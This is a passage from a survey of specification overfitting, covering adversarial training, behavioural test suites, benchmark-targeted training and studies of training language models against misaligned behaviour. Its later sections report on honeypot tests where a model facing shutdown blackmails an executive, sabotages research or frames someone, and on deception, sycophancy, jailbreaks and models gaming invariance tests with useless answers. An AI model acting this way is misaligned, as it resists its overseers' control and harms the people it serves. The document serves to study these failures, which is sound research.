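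In the rotation experiments by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 44.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 94.8% to 84.2%. The drop is clear specification overfitting, though a developer who expects attacks may accept it. Adding the rotation task raised accuracy under attack to 50.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one more percentage point. As with FIFA in fairness, combining the direct and indirect methods worked better than using the direct method alone.

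Robustness to one kind of attack carries over only partly to other changes. Athalye and colleagues note that if training limits how much any single pixel can change, the classifier gains only limited protection from attacks with another kind of limit. The AugMix paper includes a broader comparison on CIFAR-10, averaged over four networks:

| Measure (lower is better) | Standard training | Adversarial training | AugMix |
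|---|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary images | 5.4% | 17.3% | 5.1% |
| Error on corrupted images | 29.0% | 27.2% | 12.5% |
| Prediction changes between neighbouring frames | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The last row uses short videos in which an image gradually changes, for example by getting brighter. Adversarial training halved the number of changed predictions on these videos but barely helped with the larger corruptions. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, it reduced average error on corrupted images by only 0.4 points and made two of the four networks worse. This fits what Mintun and colleagues found for augmentation, because the small changes between frames are more like the changes in an attack than the larger corruptions are.

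Adversarial training can even lower the robustness it is meant to improve. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies image changes that remove some of the information identifying an object, such as a black square over part of the image, motion blur or poor lighting. With few training examples, classifiers trained on these changes were less accurate under the same changes than classifiers with ordinary training.

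The explanation starts from a simple inequality:

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + susceptibility

Susceptibility is the share of inputs for which an attack can change the prediction. Adversarial training reduces susceptibility, but can increase ordinary error by a larger amount.

Suppose, for example, that each input has one informative number, which is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and hundreds of irrelevant numbers that vary at random. An attacker can shift the informative number by up to 4.5. Adversarial training then has to fit examples at +1.5 and −1.5, so the informative number separates the classes much less clearly. With few training examples, some combination of irrelevant numbers will separate them by chance, and the classifier relies more on that combination. In the formula that Clarysse and colleagues derive, the weight on the informative number, relative to the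 rest, is proportional to the distance between the classes. That distance falls from 12 to 3, so the relative weight falls to a quarter of its previous value. As a result, attacks change the classifier's answers less often, but it makes more mistakes on inputs that haven't been attacked.

For linear classifiers with fewer examples than input dimensions, they proved that error under this kind of attack keeps rising as the attack used in training gets stronger. Experiments with real images showed a similar pattern. When classifiers had to tell water birds from land birds under changed lighting, adversarial training increased the error with fewer than 200 training images and reduced it with more. With motion blur, it increased the error with 20 images but reduced it with 50.

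In the experiments with black squares, searching more thoroughly for the worst position during training made the result worse, although it brought training closer to the test. These results contradict the common advice to train on the same changes used in the test, at least when data are scarce and the changes hide information the classifier needs. They are not examples of specification overfitting, because the optimized metric itself got worse.

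## Does training on test-like examples carry over to untested behaviour?

Researchers who write test suites and those who have studied training on them give developers different advice. Röttger and colleagues suggested collecting training examples like the tests a system failed. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained systems this way on three language tasks, then advised against it. They disagree because developers want more than a system that passes the tests. A developer who trains the review classifier on swapped names also wants it to ignore company names, and perhaps to cope better with typing errors, even if no test covers either.

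### Early experiments with challenge sets

Much of the early work concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Liu and colleagues took systems already trained for this task, trained them a little more on a challenge set, and tested them on new examples from both the challenge set and the original data. A system could do well on both, perform as it had before, or get worse on the original data.

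Training on challenge examples had three different outcomes. For sentences with a pointless negation added at the end ("and false is not true"), training on only 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between one system's scores on the original and challenge data, and the system stayed accurate on the original data. Extra training did little for misspelled sentences. For sentences with numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap for the same system, but its accuracy on the original data fell substantially.

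A system is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 sentences, and it could do well on that challenge set without arithmetic. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and the right answer for 95% of those was "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the examples right.

New examples from the same challenge set can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout that set. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) therefore made the test examples differ from the training examples in controlled ways. They trained BERT to compare numbers between 30 and 49. It did well on new examples in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 was still below 70% after 20,000 training examples. They suspect that BERT had mostly memorized pairs of numbers.

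The extra training carried over better when it taught BERT that "I baked him a cake" implies "I baked a cake for him". BERT could apply this to verbs that were not in the extra training, but it was less successful at going from simple sentences to complicated ones. In both experiments, the extra training also lowered accuracy on the original task, by about 2 points for the cake sentences and up to 6.5 points for the numbers. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar tradeoff in a model that checks statements against tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on altered tests and lowered them on the original ones.

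In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) applied the idea of controlled differences to a whole test suite. HateCheck's 29 tests each cover one functionality, such as recognizing a direct threat, and are grouped into 11 broader classes. They trained BERT on tweets labelled as hateful or not, then trained it further on HateCheck with one part withheld. They withheld each functionality in turn, then each of the seven targeted groups, then each class.

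Accuracy rose on the withheld functionalities and rose more on the withheld groups. On withheld classes it fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. So training on "No Muslim deserves to die" could help with other sentences that use negation, but training without any such sentences did not help with them. Performance on the original tweets fell significantly.

Individual tweets show how the training could both help and harm. One attacks men, a group that HateCheck doesn't cover. Training raised the model's probability that it was hateful, the correct label, from 21% to 98%. Another is a polite request for help with a scholarship, written with a space after every letter. Training lowered the model's probability that it was harmless from 98% to 1%. In HateCheck, text with spaces between the letters is always hateful, and the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing as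 a sign of hate.

### How BeLUGA measures what carries over

The 2022 study covered one task and one training method. The same two researchers then built BeLUGA, a more general method, and applied it to the three test suites published with CheckList. They later worked on the survey of specification overfitting.

| Task | Ordinary data | Model | One of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film reviews | BERT-base | Changing a person's religion should not change the verdict |
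| Paraphrase | Pairs of questions from the website Quora | BERT-base | Questions about different places do not mean the same |
| Reading comprehension | Questions on Wikipedia passages | BERT-large | A typing error in the question should not change the answer |

The suites contain up to three types of test, and BeLUGA has a loss for each. A minimum functionality test is an input with a known right answer, so training can use the ordinary loss:

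loss = −log (probability of the right answer)

For an invariance test, if p_k and q_k are the probabilities that the model gives to answer k before and after the change, then

loss = −Σ p_k × log q_k

In the sentiment suite, a directional expectation test specifies which way the prediction may move. Adding "I used to think" to a sentence of praise, for example, should not make the model more confident. Here

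loss = −log (1 − ε)

where ε is how far the prediction moved in the forbidden direction. If confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.90, ε is 0.10 and the loss is about 0.11. If confidence falls, the loss is zero.

Luz de Araujo and Roth compared four ways of training:

1. on ordinary data only
2. on ordinary data, then on the suite alone
3. on a mixture of ordinary data and the suite from the start
4. on ordinary data, then on the mixture

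For the three methods that use the suite, the researchers kept separate cases for testing. They also repeated the training many times, each time withholding a functionality, a class of functionalities or a whole type of test. To measure performance on unseen classes in the sentiment suite, for instance, they trained a model on everything except negation and tested it on negation, then did the same for fairness and each of the other classes. This gave each functionality a pass rate from a model that never trained on its class.

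The results come as a combined score, the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the suite and the score on ordinary data:

G = 2 × (pass rate) × (task score) / (pass rate + task score)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A model with a pass rate of 90% and a task score of 4% has an ordinary average of 47% but a G of under 8%.

### What carried over and what did not

In sentiment analysis, the model trained only on film reviews had a combined score of 72.94. Plain training on the suite alone then raised the score to 90.31 on functionalities the model had seen, 86.58 on unseen functionalities and 80.95 on unseen classes. On unseen types of test, the score fell to 65.98.

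A combined score doesn't show which part changed. The pass rates can be recovered by solving the formula for them, assuming every combination used the same task score. The next table gives the results for training without added regularization. The task score is accuracy, except in reading comprehension, where it is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Task and training | Task score | Pass rate, seen functionalities | Unseen functionalities | Unseen classes | Unseen test types |
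|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, ordinary data only | 91.7% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Then the suite alone | 82.3% | 100% | 91% | 80% | 55% |
| Then the mixture | 90.8% | 97% | 89% | 72% | 60% |
| Paraphrase, ordinary data only | 91.3% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Then the suite alone | 89.4% | 98% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Then the mixture | 91.8% | 97% | 70% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading, ordinary data only | 84.6% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
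| Then the suite alone | 3.8% | 90% | 45% | 34% | 24% |
| Then the mixture | 83.4% | 97% | 58% | 51% | 51% |

The sentiment model trained only on the suite passed nearly every test of a kind it had seen, but lost more than nine points of accuracy on film reviews. Despite this specification overfitting, the combined score, G, rose by 17 points. G is useful for comparing training methods, but a developer who watched only G would have missed the loss.

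How much carried over depended on the task and on how different the new tests were. For sentiment, training on the suite gained 39 points on seen functionalities, 31 on unseen ones and 19 on unseen classes. For paraphrases, the corresponding gains were 34, 9 and less than 3 points. In reading comprehension, even the better method, which mixed in ordinary data, gained 41 points on seen functionalities but almost nothing on unseen ones, and it lost 5 points on unseen classes. An ordinary test split, with new cases of familiar kinds, would have shown a pass rate of 97% without revealing this.

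Some of the transfer in sentiment analysis may also come from the model learning to give neutral verdicts. The suite includes neutral sentences and tweets about airlines, while the film reviews are all either positive or negative. A verdict counts as neutral when the probability of "positive" is between one third and two thirds, but the model trained only on reviews had an average confidence of 97%, so it can rarely have given a neutral verdict. Training on almost any part of the suite could teach it to do so, which would raise its pass rate on withheld functionalities without improving the behaviour they test.

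Leaving out one functionality isn't always an easier test than leaving out its whole class, because some functionalities come in contrasting pairs. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" If training includes only the questions about dating, the model can learn that swapping two names never matters, and it will then get all the questions about lying wrong. If the whole class is missing from training, the model has no chance to learn this false rule and can do better. A suite with only one half of such a pair could therefore make a model worse at the other half.

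### Passing tests with useless answers

The reading comprehension model trained only on the test suite passed about 90% of the tests, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some models trained this way returned only the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, which they call a degenerate solution.

The loss for invariance tests makes this possible because it doesn't depend on the right answer and is zero whenever the model is certain of the same answer before and after the change. A model that is certain of one answer for every input gets a perfect score, like the classifier that always answers "positive" in the name-swap example. In the sentiment suite, such a model also passes the directional tests, since its confidence never changes.

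The minimum functionality tests do supply right answers, but they didn't prevent this in reading comprehension. The models got nearly all of those tests right and gave useless answers only on invariance tests and ordinary questions. The suite's minimum functionality tests are short template texts, such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." Its invariance tests are altered versions of the ordinary Wikipedia passages. The models probably learned to answer the templates properly and give an empty answer to anything that looked like Wikipedia.

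When the researchers withheld the minimum functionality tests, the sentiment model similarly gave almost all film reviews one label and almost all sentences in the suite the opposite one. It labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, though only 47% were, and fewer than 1% of the withheld tests as negative, though 43% were.

The paraphrase model had less opportunity to do this because the directional tests in its suite have correct answers. When the researchers withheld the suite's minimum functionality tests, the model labelled 59% of ordinary pairs as having different meanings, close to the true figure of 63%.

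The directional tests for sentiment had a separate weakness. The model was already so confident that it had little room to become more confident, so it could hardly have failed many of the tests it passed. The loss on these tests was close to zero from the beginning, and the model learned very little from them. Luz de Araujo and Roth also doubt that confidence is the right thing to measure, since a model can be completely sure that a review is mildly positive.

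### Mixing in ordinary data

Most of the damage disappeared when the model was trained on ordinary data as well as the suite. A model that returns a full stop for every question does badly on ordinary questions, so training no longer favours it. In reading comprehension, exact matches rose from 3.8% to 83.4%, about one point below the original level.

The combined score, averaged over the three tasks and all four kinds of test (seen functionalities and the three kinds of unseen test), was 71.74 after training on ordinary data only, 56.21 after further training on the suite alone, and 78.77 after further training on the mixture. But for sentiment and paraphrases, the model trained on the suite alone had slightly higher pass rates on unseen functionalities and classes than the one trained on the mixture, as the table shows. For those two tasks, mixing protected performance on the main task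 but didn't help the model learn behaviour that the suite left out.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven methods that should help a model generalize. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too much on any one of them. Combining the best way of training with a higher dropout rate raised the average from 78.77 to 79.17, which was the highest of any combination, but the difference was very small.

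With the suite alone, some of these methods mattered much more:

| Method, with training on the suite alone | Exact matches in reading | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 56.21 |
| Higher dropout | 1.6% | 54.67 |
| Linear probing | 84.1% | 72.61 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 83.1% | 74.91 |
| Fish | 84.0% | 78.39 |

Linear probing trains only the last layer, which limits how far the model can move from what it has already learned. Invariant risk minimization looks for features whose relationship with the right answer is the same across different groups of training examples. Fish favours changes to the model that reduce the loss on several groups at once. In both methods, each functionality was one group. A rule such as "return a full stop" helps with invariance tests but not with the others, which may be why training with Fish does not produce it.

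Fish without ordinary data did almost as well as plain training with it. In the survey's terms, this combines direct optimization with an indirect method, which also worked well in the experiments on fairness and adversarial attacks. But when the researchers used invariant risk minimization on a mixture from the start, the average fell to 45.82. They think this happened because the model saw too little of the ordinary data, which counted as only one of up to 54 groups.

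Of the 24 combinations that Luz de Araujo and Roth tried, 20 significantly improved the combined score on unseen classes for sentiment, seven did for paraphrases, and none did for reading comprehension. They "do not recommend training on behavioural tests in the current technological state", though they hope that better methods will change this.

The advice seems right for reading comprehension but too strict for sentiment, where the mixture lowered accuracy by less than a point and raised the pass rate on unseen classes from 61% to 72%. A developer can't tell in advance which case applies, and has to run the same structured test, with whole classes of behaviour withheld, to find out. A developer who is prepared to run that test has less reason to follow the general advice.

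The study also did not test whether a less direct method, such as training on a more varied set of ordinary reviews, would have done better. All 24 combinations involved training on the suite, so the results only compare direct training with no attempt to improve, as in most of the fairness experiments.

### Newer language models

Today's language models are far larger than BERT, which dates from 2018, and learn from much more varied text, so a few thousand test-like examples might do less harm and teach more. But their developers also have many more benchmarks to target.

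Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much that aim explains. They distinguish training on the test data, which is cheating, from training on the test task, which is any use of knowledge about the test during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to the training text, or choose the mix of text based on the benchmark scores of small models trained on it. They regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

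They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K of mathematical word problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and training, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

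Then they gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is not statistically significant. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, as would be expected if the newer ones had already received similar training.

In a second experiment, the team deliberately produced the advantage by giving some of the older models extra training. These models scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, a gap close to that between the new and old models. Training both groups further removed the gap.

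They also checked whether newer models had memorized the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually score a model by which of four answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this scoring. When the team listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models were ahead by roughly as much as on MMLU. Both formats used the same questions, so the newer models had probably become better at the multiple-choice format.

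This resembles what happened with BERT. The improvement carried over to other tests in the same format but not to the same questions in a different format. Performance did not get worse in any of these comparisons.

Solving 600,000 problems can teach a model some mathematics, so the older models may have caught up by learning something useful. Equal scores after equal training show that the newer models had no remaining advantage on the benchmark, but their original advantage may still have been useful to somebody who needs word problems solved.

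Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, addressed part of this objection by training each model on only one problem with a known answer. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It writes several solutions to each question, and training rewards those that reach the most common final answer. This can make the model more consistent and more familiar with the expected format, but it gives the model hardly any new facts about mathematics.

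They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of small language models built for mathematics, and to several versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, the further-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 27 points higher than the original on average. After every model had done the same practice, the gap nearly disappeared, and the original scored higher than some of the further-trained versions.

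DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can add lasting reasoning ability. Whether gains from extra training are narrow may therefore depend on whether the training contains anything the model could not already do.

Practising on the benchmark's questions could itself be overfitting. To check, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half the questions of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This rules out memorized answers, but both halves share a format and subject. Neither this study nor the one on older and newer models withheld whole classes of behaviour as BeLUGA did, so they provide little evidence about behaviour less similar to the benchmark. The Qwen models were also small,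 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest current systems may behave differently.

Developers now look for overlap between their training tasks and the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check on 1,535 tasks for training agents, which are systems that carry out long jobs on a computer. The team compared each task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of check can find copies and close paraphrases, but it isn't designed to find tasks that share only the tests' form. In the multiple-choice experiments, the form was enough to produce a 7-point advantage.

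### Coding tests that ask for more than the task does

Withheld tests are a good check only if they measure what people want. SWE-bench grades coding agents with tests that the agents never see, but Aggarwal and Hu found unstated requirements in many of these tests, which makes high scores less convincing.

In one task, an agent has to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the software returns exactly "0-0-0". An agent that stopped the crash by returning what the user typed, as the software already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

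To estimate how often unstated requirements cause tests to reject correct solutions, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen only those requirements in the flagged tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They reran 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best submissions, and 61% passed. Because loosening any test makes it reject less, they also made the same model loosen tests that had not been flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed solutions passed, most of them from five tasks. The difference suggests that many of the rejected solutions on flagged tasks were correct, though probably not all 61%. If all of them were, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

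Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the same 30 submissions.

These faults affect what a rising score means. An agent that returns "0-0-0" has guessed the detail, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered it from training. Training agents on tasks with tests like this rewards them for matching one programmer's arbitrary choices, which is unlikely to help with anyone else's software. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models to reproduce the unstated details from the task description, with and without the surrounding code, to separate memory from inference. A simpler precaution is to report results on flagged and unflagged tasks separately, since an improvement only on the flagged tasks would be a reason to suspect that the agent had learned the benchmark.

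## Direct and indirect training of language models against misaligned behaviour

Most of the experiments so far, including the BeLUGA study, compare training on a metric with not trying to improve it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, is closer to a head-to-head comparison. The researchers trained copies of one model on different datasets and gave every copy the same test. Some of the datasets were very similar to the test, and others were quite unlike it.

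A language model working on its own should not act against the people it works for. Researchers call violations of this requirement misaligned behaviour.

### A motive and an opportunity

In the best-known scenario, the model reads and answers emails and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the approval of the company's leaders, and that he is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair.

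Anthropic calls such a scenario a honeypot. The specification metric is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. The metric was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools such as email. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

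### Honeypots, reasons and advice

The team began with direct optimization. It had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses, keeping only those in which the assistant did not act unethically. This reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

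Next, the team changed the responses by adding a paragraph to the model's system prompt while generating them, then deleting it before training. The paragraph told the model, for instance, to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. The new responses made the same choices, but more of them explained why the unethical option was wrong. Training on the best version reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 3%.

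In the least test-like of the chat datasets, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice", the dilemma is the user's. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should more often be allowed to act without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks and suggests who should make the decision. It has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

| Training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
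|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines and gives ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the responses | | 19% |

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* reports a result of zero for advice, but the detailed results show about 1%, level with the largest honeypot dataset.

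The fall from 15% to 3% is the most striking result from the honeypot data, but it doesn't show whether direct training is better or worse than indirect training, because both datasets are direct. They use the same kind of prompt and differ in the content of their answers. The amount of data doesn't explain the fall, since the team got similar results when it repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset.

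The comparison between honeypots and advice does concern directness. Training on the advice produced the same score as training on the honeypots with about one twenty-eighth of the data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers should train on whatever most resembles the test. However, the two datasets also differ in quality. Claude drafted each piece of advice, reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution (the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave), and rewrote it to fit better. Training on advice that had not been revised this way barely helped.

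The unrewritten advice came from a model with extra instructions about Anthropic's principles, much like the honeypot responses that gave 3%. So with responses produced in roughly the same way, the honeypots did far better than the advice (3% against 19%), though with about ten times as much data. Kutasov and colleagues report no experiment in which they rewrote the honeypot responses too, so we can't tell how much of the final advice dataset's advantage comes from being less direct and how much from better answers.

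The advice was also not fully independent of the test. To generate it, the team first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour they were worried about, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The advice is therefore distant from the test in form but fairly close in subject. The team also tried many versions of its datasets and compared their scores on the honeypots, so the best version's score is partly a result of selection.

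Anthropic's automated alignment assessment is a better check because it covers a wider range of misaligned behaviour. On an older version, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training a model to behave well in honeypots can suppress the measured failure without reducing misalignment on held-out measures. This gain does not transfer, but it is not specification overfitting, because they don't report that anything got worse. Quality could also explain the advice-trained model's better score, since a careful editor had rewritten the advice but not the honeypots.

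Anthropic's released models loosely fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. The models differ in many other ways, so honeypot training may not be the reason.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). In that case the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix, whereas a test for blackmail in a fictional office samples only part of a much larger problem.

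In another experiment, the team took chat exercises in refusing harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and made the system prompts more varied. The requests stayed the same, but the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. These changes made the training more like the test in form, whereas the advice data was closer to it in subject. This is another reason to doubt that every dataset can be ranked on a single scale of directness.

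### Documents and stories about AI

The team also tried teaching the principles without example conversations. It trained models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It added stories to these documents in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its reasons. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none specifically targeted blackmail or the other honeypots.

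Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This can't be compared with the fall from 22% to 1%, because these models started from an earlier stage of training and the figures cover only blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards good answers.

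Independent researchers have tested a similar idea on much smaller models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They tested the models on short scenarios with two possible actions. For example, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

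The team drew 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and 1,503 from textbooks. For each article question, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and thousands more in which the AI chooses badly. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions, which served as a held-out specification.

| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
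|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Remove most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Add documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Add documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The gain from good examples carried over fully to the textbook questions, and it mostly persisted after the researchers trained the models further as chat assistants. When they told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good examples chose badly on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

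This result is not a clear success for indirect training. Reading documents is very different from answering questions, but the researchers wrote the documents from the test questions, so their subject matter is about as close to the test as it could be. The textbook questions are also a fairly easy check on transfer, because the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions, and both ask for a choice between two actions in a scenario about AI safety.

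Tice and colleagues also tried two less direct sets of stories. One placed friendly AI companions in old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and the other followed a virtuous character through many places and periods. Both produced far smaller improvements than the documents based on the questions. The researchers suggest this may be mainly because those documents were more similar to the test.

This counts against the idea that uplifting fiction is enough, but it doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's result. Tice and colleagues suspect that models this small can't apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions. Much of fiction is also scenery and plot. Anthropic's models are more capable, and its stories described at length how the AI reached its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes such stories work.

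The test questions also can't show whether the stories improve behaviour elsewhere. Testing that would require a measure very different from both datasets. Tice and colleagues did give their models a personality questionnaire, and found that the question-based documents had little effect on general personality.

Average performance on seven ordinary benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47% when models were trained on the good documents, depending on when the documents appeared in training. This meets the definition of specification overfitting, although the team had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance.

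### Good examples with bad effects

Both groups assume that a model will learn the right lesson from well-chosen examples. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that this assumption can fail. They trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on advice that was right in its own setting, such as telling researchers to keep their data so that others could check their results. The models then tended to recommend keeping the data of mobile app users too, where doing so would violate the users' privacy.

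| Appropriate training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of users' data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |

The ranges cover the four models. Another language model judged the answers. In a third pair of subjects, training on factual accounts of dangerous behaviour, such as animals leaping from cliffs, also made the models' advice on physical safety worse, though less so for two of them.

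The explanation is partly a matter of arithmetic. Inside a network, a question becomes a list of numbers h, and a layer multiplies it by a table of weights W. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output changes by

hΔW

Two questions with similar internal representations h therefore get similar changes, even if they need different answers. Bakman and colleagues found that the training and test questions had similar representations, and that training shifted them in similar directions. When they reduced this similarity during training, misaligned answers became much less common in most cases.

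If a developer had added the research advice to improve a score on research questions, the damage to privacy would be specification overfitting. A broad safety test might not have revealed it, since the trained models got only slightly worse or not worse at all on three general benchmarks. A held-out specification must differ from the training data to be useful, but here the damage appeared on questions that looked much like the training examples and called for a different answer.

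In attempts to repair the damage, direct data worked better than general safety data. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the size of the original dataset, did not reliably reduce the privacy problem. Adding 50 good answers to questions about users' privacy brought misaligned answers back to about their original level. Those 50 came from the same pool as the test questions, so the comparison favours them. Still, a developer who knows which subject has gone wrong should probably include some good examples on that subject. Bakman and colleagues point out that it is difficult to find out which subjects are at risk.

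The team built its main datasets to produce this effect, writing each test question to match a training example. To see whether it could also happen by accident, they picked 391 examples from Dolly, a widely used training set, in which the model has to choose between options such as types of vehicle. A model trained on these made unfair choices between groups of people more often than one trained on 391 random examples. Because the team had searched for these examples, the result doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary training.

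This doesn't show that Anthropic's advice data had such an effect, but using only good answers doesn't rule it out. It also isn't clear that explaining the principle would help. Telling the models in Bakman's study that the right behaviour depends on context reduced the privacy problem by at most 6 percentage points, and sometimes made things worse in the other two subjects. Putting a few good answers from the affected subject in the prompt worked much better. But a one-line reminder is weak teaching, and the study did not train any model on reasons.

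### Improving several benchmarks together

Direct training can also generalise if its target is broad enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so this is not independent evidence.

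For each failure, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark b, the measure of progress was

closed(b) = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, it has closed half the distance to a perfect score. The agents' overall target was the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark to get a good result. A method that closes half the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of one third but a geometric mean of zero, because the geometric mean is the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together.

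The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and saw their scores, but never saw the test questions, and a monitor blocked methods that used benchmark data. This is direct optimization because the agents kept whatever raised the scores, although it doesn't involve training on the tests or close copies of them.

For each of the ten failures, the researchers kept an additional benchmark hidden from the agents. In every case, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the original model on the hidden one. The researchers then ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model plays another's users and surroundings over several turns and looks for bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

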